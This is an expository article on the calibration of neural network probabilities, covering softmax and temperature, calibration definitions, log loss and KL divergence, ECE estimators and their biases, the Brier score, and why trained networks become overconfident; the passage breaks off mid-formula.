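# Calibration of neural network outputs and the assumption that logits match true uncertainty

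## What logits are and what calibration asks of them

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and computes a score for each answer it could give. A further calculation turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which most users read as probabilities. Calibration means that these probabilities match what happens, so 80% of the answers that a calibrated network gives with 80% confidence are right. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated chance of rain. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts that gave a chance between 40% and 49%, so those chances were a little low.

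Calibration matters whenever somebody acts on a model's probabilities. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case, the best rule is to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 0.8, but that rule works only if cases given a probability of 0.8 turn out to be real 80% of the time. More recently, cognitive scientists have also compared a model's probabilities with the shares of people who chose each answer, and read the match as a sign of how humanlike the model is.

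### From logits to probabilities

Researchers call the raw scores logits. A logit can be any real number, positive or negative. The function that converts logits into probabilities is the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of option k and pₖ its probability. For three options with logits 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.39 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 62.99, gives the probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Language models use the same formula. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) notes that their input is the preceding text and their options are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's vocabulary.

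Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Logits of 104, 102 and 100 give the same probabilities as logits of 4, 2 and 0, which are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The addition multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, and the division cancels it. A logit therefore has meaning only relative to the other logits. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The top two logits here differ by 2, so the first probability is e², or about 7.4, times the second.

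Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number can change the probabilities but not their ranking. Dividing the logits by a number T, the temperature, is the same as multiplying them by β = 1/T, the inverse temperature. Both names come from statistical physics, where the same formula describes how likely a system is to occupy each of its energy states. At T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The bottom option's probability is now more than five times what it was. As T grows, the three probabilities approach one third each, and as T shrinks towards zero, the top option's probability approaches 1. Someone who can see only the probabilities can still make this adjustment. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each probability to the power β and dividing by the new total gives exactly the same result as scaling the logits.

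Accuracy depends only on which option ranks first. Two networks whose logits differ by a factor of ten therefore make exactly the same mistakes, while one of them looks far more certain than the other. The softmax guarantees positive numbers that add up to one, and it would do so for logits picked at random. Whether 0.867 deserves to be read as 87% depends on the scale of the logits, and only a comparison with outcomes can settle that. (Practitioners who choose T on held-out data to repair a network's confidence call the method temperature scaling.)

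### Three strengths of calibration

The weakest of the common definitions looks only at the answer the model ranks first. Write Y for the correct label, Ŷ for the top-ranked answer and c for the confidence, meaning the probability of that answer. A model is confidence calibrated if

P(Y = Ŷ | confidence = c) = c, for every c.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used this definition in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which made calibration a mainstream concern in deep learning. In their example, 80 of 100 predictions made with 0.8 confidence should be right. The definition does not constrain the probabilities assigned to the other outcomes. In *Hierarchies of Calibration*, Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) construct a forecast that always assigns (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to three outcomes whose real frequencies are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). It is confidence calibrated because the top-ranked outcome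 occurs 40% of the time. But it ranks the first outcome above the second, which is more common, and gives the rarest outcome three times its real probability.

*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) describes two hypothetical classifiers in a self-driving car. Both assign a probability of 0.9 to "no creature" for the same image, but one puts the remaining 0.1 on "person" and the other puts it on "animal". A check of confidence alone cannot distinguish them, though the car might need to behave quite differently in each case.

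A stronger definition covers the whole probability vector. If f(X) is the vector that the model outputs for input X, it requires

P(Y = k | f(X) = s) = sₖ, for every option k and every vector s.

Calibration of the full output requires that, among all inputs for which the model outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 70% belong to the first class, 20% to the second and 10% to the third. A model can fail this requirement even if it passes a separate test for each class, known as class-wise calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues give an example with six equally common outputs that passes both the class-wise test and the confidence test. Two of its outputs give the second class a probability of 0.1, but that class occurs 20% of the time after (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and never after (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Because the two outputs are equally common, these rates average to 10%, and the class-wise test does not detect the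 errors.

The stronger definition takes more data to check. With many options, hardly any two inputs receive the same vector, so there are few cases from which to count how often each outcome occurs. Resin and colleagues consider whole-vector calibration very hard to check except in problems with two outcomes. They also reasonably object to the names. Guo and colleagues called confidence calibration "perfect calibration", although it is much weaker than whole-vector calibration, which others call canonical, strong, multiclass or auto-calibration. "Top-label calibration" has had two different meanings. Because the names are used inconsistently, a reader needs to check the formula to know what a claim of perfect calibration means.

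Stronger still is calibration for each single input x:

P(Y = k | X = x) = fₖ(x), for every option k and every input x.

Suppose a model outputs (0.7, 0.3) for two equally common kinds of scan, and the disease is present in 90% of one kind and 50% of the other. The average is 70%, so the model satisfies the whole-vector definition, yet it is wrong by 20 percentage points for every patient. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes the general point that the usual definitions hold on average over a group of inputs and don't guarantee calibration for any particular input. Ordinary test sets cannot be used to check the per-input condition, because each scan has only one label, which can neither confirm nor refute a probability of 70%. When many people have labelled the same item, calibration can be measured one input at a time, as Baan, Aziz and colleagues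 (2022) do in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*.

### Why calibration is not enough

If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated, both in confidence and over whole probability vectors. However, these forecasts do not help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues explain how this can happen by proving that a classifier satisfies the whole-vector definition if it sorts the inputs into groups, in any way, and outputs for each input the label frequencies of its group. Putting all the days in one group produces the forecaster above, and giving every distinct input its own group produces the true conditional distribution. Infinitely many calibrated classifiers lie between these two, differing in how much of the available information they use. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007),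 in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, therefore set forecasters the goal of being as sharp as possible (concentrating probability on few outcomes) while staying calibrated.

### Log loss, proper scoring rules and KL divergence

A score that rewards both qualities has to look at each forecast together with its outcome. The usual choice for neural networks is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which also goes by the names cross-entropy and log loss. It is the average, over n test cases, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened:

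NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. For the probabilities 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the loss is 0.14 nats if the top option is correct, 2.14 if the middle one is and 4.14 if the bottom one is. A confident mistake produces a large loss, and assigning a probability of exactly zero to something that happens makes the loss infinite.

NLL is a strictly proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true distribution of the outcome, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, a forecaster who knows that the chance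 of rain is 70% does best by announcing 100%. Squaring the difference gives the Brier score, which is strictly proper. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because any forecast that gives the most likely outcome the highest probability gets the same expected score.

NLL is proper even though it ignores every probability except the one for the correct label. Silva Filho and colleagues address this apparent conflict with the forecasts (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the first option occurs, both forecasts have a loss of 0.22 nats. But if the true probabilities are (0.8, 0.2, 0), the second option occurs in one case out of five, and then the forecast that gave it only 0.1 has the higher loss. Over many cases, the average loss is 0.50 nats for the first forecast and 0.64 nats for the second.

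The general argument runs through KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when outcomes follow another. For true probabilities q and predicted probabilities p,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ).

Splitting the logarithm of the ratio shows that KL divergence equals the cross-entropy, or expected log loss, −Σₖ qₖ log pₖ, minus the entropy of q, −Σₖ qₖ log qₖ. In the earlier example with logits 4, 2 and 0, suppose the labels of such items really split 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, which are the softmax probabilities at T = 2. Predicting with the T = 1 probabilities then gives an expected log loss of 0.99 nats. Predicting with the true probabilities gives 0.83, the entropy, so the divergence is 0.16. Exchanging the two distributions gives 0.12, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

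KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. This follows from the inequality log u ≤ u − 1, which holds with equality only at u = 1. Setting u = pₖ/qₖ and averaging with the weights qₖ shows that −KL(q ‖ p) is at most zero. For a given input x, the expected loss is the entropy of the true label distribution plus this divergence. The entropy does not depend on the model, so a better model can reduce only the divergence, which is zero exactly when the model outputs the true distribution. This holds for every input, so the true conditional distribution also minimises expected NLL across inputs. NLL can therefore fix the scale of the logits, which accuracy cannot. The result applies to the whole population and to a model free to output any distribution, so it gives no guarantee for a network fitted to a finite training set.

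A low NLL still does not prove good calibration, as a small example from Silva Filho and colleagues makes plain. Their classifier sorts ten items into three classes and produces only two distinct outputs:

| Output | Items | Actual class frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.0) | 4 | (0.75, 0.25, 0.00) |
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 6 | (0.17, 0.50, 0.33) |

The model's average log loss is 1.12 nats. Replacing each output with the actual frequencies in its row would remove the calibration part of the loss, 0.29, and leave 0.83. But the bottom row mixes two kinds of items: two have true probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and four have (0, 0.5, 0.5). A model that distinguished them would reduce the loss to 0.64, the lowest possible with these inputs. The remaining 0.19 comes from giving different inputs the same output. No calibration test can detect it, a point that *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*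 (2026) develops for scoring rules in general. Conversely, *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) warns that a complex model can reach a low loss through high accuracy while remaining poorly calibrated.

### What "true uncertainty" can mean

So far "true" has meant the real probability of each label given the input. Papers that compare a model with "true uncertainty" may mean this probability, how often the model is right, or the spread of human answers. These can differ, as in a vocabulary test where people hear the word "hoe" and choose among four pictures, only one of which shows a hoe.

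How often a model is right depends on both the model and the test. A model that picks the correct picture on 70% of similar items should have a confidence of about 0.7 on them, and if further training raises its accuracy, its confidence should rise to match. Confidence calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, and the expected calibration error (ECE) summarises departures from it.

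The real probability of each label does not depend on the model. For a clear picture of a hoe, the probability of the label "hoe" is close to 1, however badly the model performs. The probability does depend on what the input contains. For example, the chance of rain given today's temperature differs from the chance given temperature and air pressure, and both are correct.

The spread of human answers is the share of people who choose each picture, and it depends on who is asked. Three-year-olds may be split across all four pictures when nearly all adults choose the same one, although the correct answer is the same for both groups. In some tasks, this spread is also the best available meaning of the label probability. When readers disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, there may be no further fact that would settle it, and Baan and colleagues treat each person's judgement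 as a draw from a distribution that belongs to the item.

A model cannot always be calibrated in its confidence and also match the spread of human answers. Suppose that on every item 60 out of 100 people choose the same answer, and evaluators count the majority answer as correct. A model that reproduces the human shares exactly has a confidence of 0.6 but is right every time, so by the standard of confidence calibration it is underconfident by 40 percentage points. Baan and colleagues conclude from cases like this that models should not be calibrated against the majority vote when people disagree.

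Comparing a model with people requires a linking hypothesis, an assumption about how a quantity inside the model corresponds to a measured human behaviour. In *DEVBENCH*, a benchmark that compares models of images and text with children and adults, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024) link logits to human choices through the softmax, choosing β to minimise the KL divergence from the human shares. They write that this link assumes "a perfect calibration between model logits and true uncertainties", and concede that the assumption is "only valid to some extent". Of the three meanings, their calculation needs the spread of human answers, which calibration in the ordinary sense does not supply. A model with the correct label probabilities would put almost all the probability on the hoe, which would not match the answers of three-year-olds. Fitting β relaxes the assumption, because the overall scale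 of the logits no longer has to be right. For a perfect match, though, the difference between two logits must still be proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two human shares, with the same factor for every item in the task.

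## Measuring calibration

Checking whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy requires labelled examples that the network did not see in training. Networks usually do better on their training examples than on new ones, so testing on training data would make high confidence look more justified than it is. For the same reason, the test should exclude any examples used to adjust the confidence after training. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested 180 image classifiers. They used 20% of the validation photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, to fit a temperature, and measured calibration on the other 80%.

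### The reliability diagram and ECE

For each held-out example, the evaluator records the network's confidence and whether its top-ranked answer was right. The next step is to sort the predictions into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and to compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | 95% interval for accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
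|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 | +0.15 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.52 to 0.83 | +0.05 |
| 0.55 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.78 | −0.05 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one bar or point for each bin. A calibrated network's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In this example, the points at 0.95 and 0.75 lie below the diagonal and the point at 0.55 lies above it. According to *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024), meteorologists drew the first such diagrams from tables like the 1920 rain table.

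The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and n is the total. The example gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Because the formula uses absolute values, overconfidence in one bin cannot offset underconfidence in another. Subtracting the overall accuracy (0.73) from the average confidence (0.81) would give 0.08. One variant uses the square root of the average squared gap, which is 0.11 here and gives large gaps more weight.

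### How bins and sample size distort ECE

Real networks rarely produce just three levels of confidence, so the evaluator has to choose where to divide the bins, and this choice affects the result. The most common choice is 15 bins of equal width. If the two lower groups in the example share one bin, its 50 predictions have an average confidence of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.66. The overconfidence at 0.75 and the underconfidence at 0.55 almost cancel, so ECE falls from 0.10 to 0.08 even though the predictions are the same.

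Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add to it. For any set of bins, they construct a case where the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In every bin, the model's probabilities are too high half the time and too low half the time. They also found hidden error in an image classifier they had already recalibrated on ImageNet. Its measured calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as large.

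Finer bins tend to inflate ECE instead, because each one holds fewer predictions. If a network has an 80% chance of being right on each of 20 predictions, its observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.07 on average, by chance alone. ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, so these errors don't cancel out. A perfectly calibrated network that made the 100 predictions in the table would have an ECE of about 0.05 on average, half of the 0.10 computed above. Only the interval for the top group excludes the stated confidence, so the data establish overconfidence at 0.95 but not the other two gaps.

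Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied this bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They generated artificial predictions that resembled the outputs of ten image classifiers, so they knew the true calibration error and could compare the estimates with it. The upward bias was greatest for perfectly calibrated models. In another simulation, they needed more than 10,000 predictions to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

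The bias also differs between networks. A bin's observed accuracy varies most when the true accuracy is near 50%, so less accurate networks tend to have a larger upward bias. Minderer and colleagues found that, because of this difference, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks in one family of image classifiers appeared better or worse calibrated.

No choice of bins removes both problems. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) adapts a theorem showing that no formula can estimate ECE accurately for every possible distribution of data, however large the sample. When confidence varies continuously, hardly any two predictions have the same confidence, and each prediction has only one outcome. The true accuracy could swing up and down between neighbouring confidence values without being detectable from the data. Every estimate of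 ECE therefore relies on the assumption that accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

### Better ways to estimate calibration error

The simplest improvement is to use equal-mass bins, which all hold the same number of predictions. Networks tend to be very confident, so one or two equal-width bins usually determine most of the ECE, as Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*. The other bins may hold too few predictions to estimate accuracy reliably. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tested.

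ECESweep, the method proposed by Roelofs and colleagues, chooses the number of bins by assuming that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises. It divides the predictions into two equal-mass bins, then three, then four, and stops when some bin has a lower accuracy than the bin below it. It treats that dip as noise and computes ECE with the previous number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues tested ECESweep by using it to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. It led to the same choice as their best estimate of the true error in seven cases, compared with three for the usual 15-bin ECE. For models that were already perfectly calibrated, ECESweep had more bias than an older "debiased" estimator, which estimates how much of each bin's gap is due to chance and subtracts that amount.

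Splitting the data in half is another way to avoid the upward bias. The first half shows whether the network is overconfident or underconfident in each bin. The second half gives the size of the gap, which counts as negative if its direction is opposite to the one found in the first half. *V-ECE* (2026) shows that estimators of this kind are unbiased for the average absolute gap if the first half gives the right direction in every bin. A wrong direction can only bias the estimate downward.

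Smooth ECE does not use bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran developed it partly because exact ECE can jump after a tiny change in the predictions. Suppose half of all items are positive and a calibrated model gives every item a probability of 0.5. If the model instead gave 0.501 to the positives and 0.499 to the negatives, its ECE would jump from 0 to 0.499. Their bounds imply that smooth ECE stays below 0.07 in this case.

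To compute smooth ECE, Błasiok and Nakkiran estimate the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence from all the predictions, giving the most weight to those nearby. The weights follow a bell curve whose width determines the amount of smoothing. A wider curve gives a smaller error, so exactly one width equals the error it produces, and this value is the smooth ECE. The matching reliability diagram is a continuous curve with a shaded band for uncertainty. Bins remain a reasonable choice when a forecaster uses only a few values, as in Błasiok and Nakkiran's example of Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10%. The practical difference may also be small. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, 2024) reports that binned ECE closely tracked a smoothed version on trained image classifiers.

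Chatterjee and Barber propose another measure without bins, called rankECE. It sorts the predictions by confidence and computes an error for each one by subtracting the confidence from 1 if the prediction is right or from 0 if it is wrong. It then multiplies each error by the next one in the list and averages the products. Neighbouring predictions have nearly the same confidence, so if the network is overconfident at that level, both errors tend to be negative and their product tends to be positive. Errors due to luck are independent, so their products average to zero. The result estimates the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Its expected value is never too high, and it is only slightly too low unless accuracy changes erratically with confidence.

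### Errors outside the top-ranked answer

When an evaluator applies these estimators only to the top-ranked answer, they share the blind spot of confidence calibration. Classwise ECE covers the other probabilities by repeating the calculation for each class. For class k, the evaluator takes the probability that the network gave to k on every example, sorts these probabilities into bins, and compares their average in each bin with how often k was the correct label. The final figure is the average over all K classes:

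classwise ECE = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_b (n_bk / n) · |freq(b, k) − prob(b, k)|

Nixon and colleagues, who call this static calibration error, also show that a single overall figure can miss much of the error within classes. They recalibrated an ImageNet classifier by replacing each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, and ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015. When they measured the error separately for each class, it fell only from 0.224 to 0.181.

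When classwise ECE covers 1,000 classes, most of the probabilities are close to zero, and their many tiny gaps can outweigh the larger ones in the average. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) warns that if the average weights classes by their size, large classes can hide poor calibration on small ones. Kumar and colleagues let the evaluator choose the weights, so that a rare but dangerous disease can count for more. Classwise ECE still misses errors that appear only in the whole probability vector, and it does not resolve disagreement among annotators about the label.

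### The Brier score and skill over the base rate

A low ECE does not show that the probabilities are useful. In the example with 100 predictions, there are two easy ways to bring ECE down to zero. One is to replace every confidence with the overall accuracy, 0.73, and the other is to replace it with the accuracy of its own group. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), distinguishes the two. So does the log loss for the same right-or-wrong outcomes:

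| Confidence given to the three groups | ECE | Brier score | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 (original) | 0.10 | 0.204 | 0.641 |
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.73 | 0 | 0.197 | 0.583 |
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0 | 0.191 | 0.568 |

The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier = Σ_b (n_b / n)(conf(b) − acc(b))² − Σ_b (n_b / n)(acc(b) − a)² + a(1 − a)

Here a is the overall accuracy. The first term, calibration, is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. The second term, resolution, measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from a. It lowers the score because a network with high resolution separates likely correct predictions from likely wrong ones. The last term is the score for always giving a as the confidence. For the original confidences, the sum is 0.0125 − 0.0061 + 0.1971 = 0.2035. This split is exact when all predictions in a group have the same confidence,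 and needs small corrections when their confidences vary.

The Brier skill score compares a model with a constant forecast. It equals 1 minus the Brier score divided by its last term. The original network has a skill of −0.03, so always stating 73% would have been slightly better. Replacing each confidence with its group's accuracy raises the skill to 0.03. This recalibration removes the calibration term but doesn't change the resolution, which is small.

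Comparisons of networks or recalibration methods should therefore report the Brier score or NLL alongside ECE. NLL is the better choice when small probabilities matter. If an event happens, NLL penalizes a forecast of 0.0001 much more than one of 0.01, while the Brier score penalizes them almost equally. The Brier score is less sensitive to a few wrong labels, because no single prediction can add more than 1 to the sum being averaged. Neither score can replace ECE, since both also depend on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues found that both were highly correlated with classification error, so they also compared networks after removing the part that accuracy could predict. Plotting sharpness can also help. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that choosing between two recalibration methods was much harder when smooth reliability diagrams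 left sharpness out.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested four open models on Python tasks. One measure of confidence was the average probability a model gave to the tokens it wrote. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 tasks, only 6.5% of CodeLlama's programs passed the tests, although its average confidence was about 0.95. Treated as probabilities of passing, these confidences had a Brier score of 0.856.

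Rathnasuriya and Yang then fitted a curve that converts confidence into a chance of passing, and applied it to held-out programs. The Brier score fell to 0.061. But always predicting a 6.5% chance of passing would also score 0.061 (0.065 × 0.935), and the skill score was 0.001. Across all four models, two benchmarks and several measures of confidence, the highest skill score after recalibration was 0.041.

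Recalibration corrected the overall level of confidence, but the original scores contained little information about which programs would pass. CodeLlama's average confidence was slightly higher for its failing programs (0.956) than for its passing ones (0.943), and the 10% of programs with the highest confidence all failed. This conflicts with the assumption behind ECESweep that accuracy rises with confidence. The four models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

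### Checking logits against exact probabilities

In some simulations, researchers can calculate the right probability for every input and so check a network's probability for a single input, which ordinary test sets don't allow. Dentelski (2026) does this for quantum error correction in *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps*. An error-correcting code stores one logical bit in many physical qubits, and a program called a decoder uses indirect measurements to infer whether noise has flipped that bit. The paper's neural decoder outputs a single logit. Its sign gives the answer, and its size should equal the log odds that the answer is right, ln(p / (1 − p)).

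Dentelski compares the logits with simulated outcomes by fitting a calibration slope α:

log odds of being right = α × size of the logit

A slope of 1 means the logits have the right scale on average, and a slope below 1 means the network is overconfident. The slope multiplies the logits, as the inverse temperature β does. With 100 million simulated runs in each of eight settings, the fitted slopes ranged from 0.92 to 1.035. At a slope of 0.92, a logit of 4 corresponds to a 97.5% chance of being right, while the softmax gives 98.2%. In some settings, no single slope described the data well.

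A slope near 1 still doesn't mean that the probability for each input is right. For the smallest code, Dentelski calculated the exact probabilities for every possible set of measurements and compared two decoders with them: the network and a conventional algorithm that compares the most likely error patterns behind the two possible answers. The algorithm's scores had almost the right scale, since the best single factor for rescaling them was 1.04, but their average KL divergence from the exact probabilities was 0.012 nats, and rescaling removed only 1% of it. The network's divergence was 0.0015 nats, and rescaling by 0.89 reduced it to about 0.0005.

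The training data may explain much of the network's remaining error. The network had trained on a mixture of five noise levels without receiving the level as an input, and Dentelski tested it at the highest level. Its logits were within 0.0005 nats of the right probabilities for the mixture, but they were too confident for that level.

The exact calculation is not feasible for larger codes, but log loss still shows which decoder is closer to the correct probabilities. The entropy part of the expected loss is the same for both decoders, so the difference between their losses estimates the difference between their KL divergences. This works for any two models tested on the same data. On the largest code, the conventional algorithm had a lower loss than the network, 0.009 nats against 0.012, the reverse of the result for the smallest code.

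### What a calibration report should state

A report of calibration should name the test data, confirm that neither training nor recalibration used them, and give the number of predictions. It should also state how many bins the evaluator used, whether they had equal width or equal mass, whether the calculation squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy, and whether the result covers only the top-ranked answer or every class. If it reports "smooth ECE", it should give the formula, because *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists two different measures with that name.

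Every estimate should come with an interval. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the evaluator repeatedly draws a sample of the same size from the test predictions, with replacement, and recomputes ECE. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling adds chance variation, which tends to push ECE up, so the interval may not contain the original estimate. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) notes this possibility for smooth ECE and also reports versions with equal-width and equal-mass bins, which is good practice. It also helps to simulate the ECE of a perfectly calibrated network with the same confidences, by making each prediction right with a probability equal to its confidence.

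For the example with 100 predictions, the report would give an ECE of 0.10 with a bootstrap interval, and state that the ECE was computed for the top-ranked answer from absolute gaps in three groups. It would also give the average ECE for a perfectly calibrated network (0.05), the accuracy (73%), and the Brier scores of the network (0.204) and a constant forecast (0.197).

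## Why training makes networks overconfident and which choices prevent it

A network trained with log loss can keep lowering that loss long after it has stopped making mistakes on its training examples. If it assigns logits of 4, 2 and 0 to an example's three classes and the first class is correct, the loss is 0.14 nats. Doubling the logits leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the confidence from 0.87 to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02. No finite logits bring the loss to zero, so scaling up the logits of a correctly classified example always lowers the loss further.

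Larger logits can raise the loss on new examples because the network gets some of them wrong. Suppose that many test examples have the logits 4, 2 and 0, and that the top option is correct for 80% of them and the middle option for the other 20%. Doubling the logits lowers the loss on each correct answer by 0.12 nats but raises the loss on each mistake from 2.14 to 4.02. The average loss on these examples rises from 0.54 to 0.82. Accuracy is still 80%, but the network now assigns the top option a probability of 98%.

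Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, tracked this process in a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. They trained it for 350 passes (epochs) through CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. After epoch 150, the training loss broadly kept falling, but the test loss rose sharply, entirely because of images that the network misclassified. The network grew steadily more confident in these wrong answers too, and ECE rose. Larger weights in the last layer are enough to produce this effect, because they enlarge the logits.

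### From Guo and colleagues to current vision models

Guo and colleagues had already connected overconfidence with this kind of overfitting in 2017. They compared LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues then varied one feature at a time. Expected calibration error grew substantially as they made a ResNet deeper, and also as they gave its layers more filters. Batch normalisation, which standardises the signals between layers during training, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They were careful not to claim that any of these features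 caused the overconfidence.

Their training curves for a 110-layer ResNet also show why practitioners accepted overconfidence. Test error and test loss both dropped at epoch 250, when the learning rate was cut tenfold. Test loss then climbed for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest loss would therefore have left accuracy two percentage points lower. Similarly, when Mukhoti and colleagues chose the stopping point by ECE, calibration improved but test error was significantly higher.

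Four years later, the trend towards worse calibration seemed to have ended. Among the image classifiers that Minderer and colleagues tested, two of the most accurate families, Vision Transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, were also among the best calibrated. ViT processes an image as a sequence of patches, and neither family uses convolutions (small filters that slide across the image). Within most families, larger models were still somewhat worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but they were usually better calibrated on strongly corrupted ones.

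The amount of pretraining data didn't explain the difference between families. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of one ResNet pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the three versions had ECEs of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Longer pretraining made models more accurate but worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspected that architecture was a major cause, and speculated that the lack of convolutions helped calibration.

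Later measurements make that explanation doubtful. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was better calibrated than a ViT when both were trained on labelled images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found the reverse on ImageNet, with an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt and 0.038 for a ViT. Since the ranking of the two architectures can reverse, the way they were trained probably matters at least as much as their design.

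The direction of the error had also changed. ConvNeXt and two other recent models in the study by Hekler and colleagues were underconfident. Accuracy usually falls further than confidence on unfamiliar images, which brought these models' accuracy closer to their confidence. On ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

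Hekler and colleagues did not separate the possible causes, which include architecture, pretraining data, regularisation and data augmentation. But when they adapted the models to medical images, the newer architectures lost their unusual behaviour under corruption, and ECE again rose with the error rate. They concluded that the robustness came from training on vast amounts of similar data.

According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), calibration is substantially less studied in vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The paper cites earlier reports of persistent overconfidence in GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured four newer models on four datasets. With a confidence score based on the models' probabilities, ECE on MMMU-Pro-Vision ranged from 0.17 to 0.58. Letting the models reason before answering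 made this confidence score less well calibrated in most cases. For InternVL3 on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200.

### When training does produce calibration

The true label probabilities minimise expected log loss, but real networks don't reach that minimum, so this fact can't explain why some of them are well calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, prove that a much weaker condition is enough. They consider problems with two possible answers, coded 0 and 1, where f(x) is the network's probability for answer 1. An adjustment κ replaces each output with another number and uses no further information about the input. For log loss, or any other strictly proper loss ℓ, f is perfectly calibrated if and only if

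E[ℓ(y, f(x))] ≤ E[ℓ(y, κ(f(x)))], for every adjustment κ.

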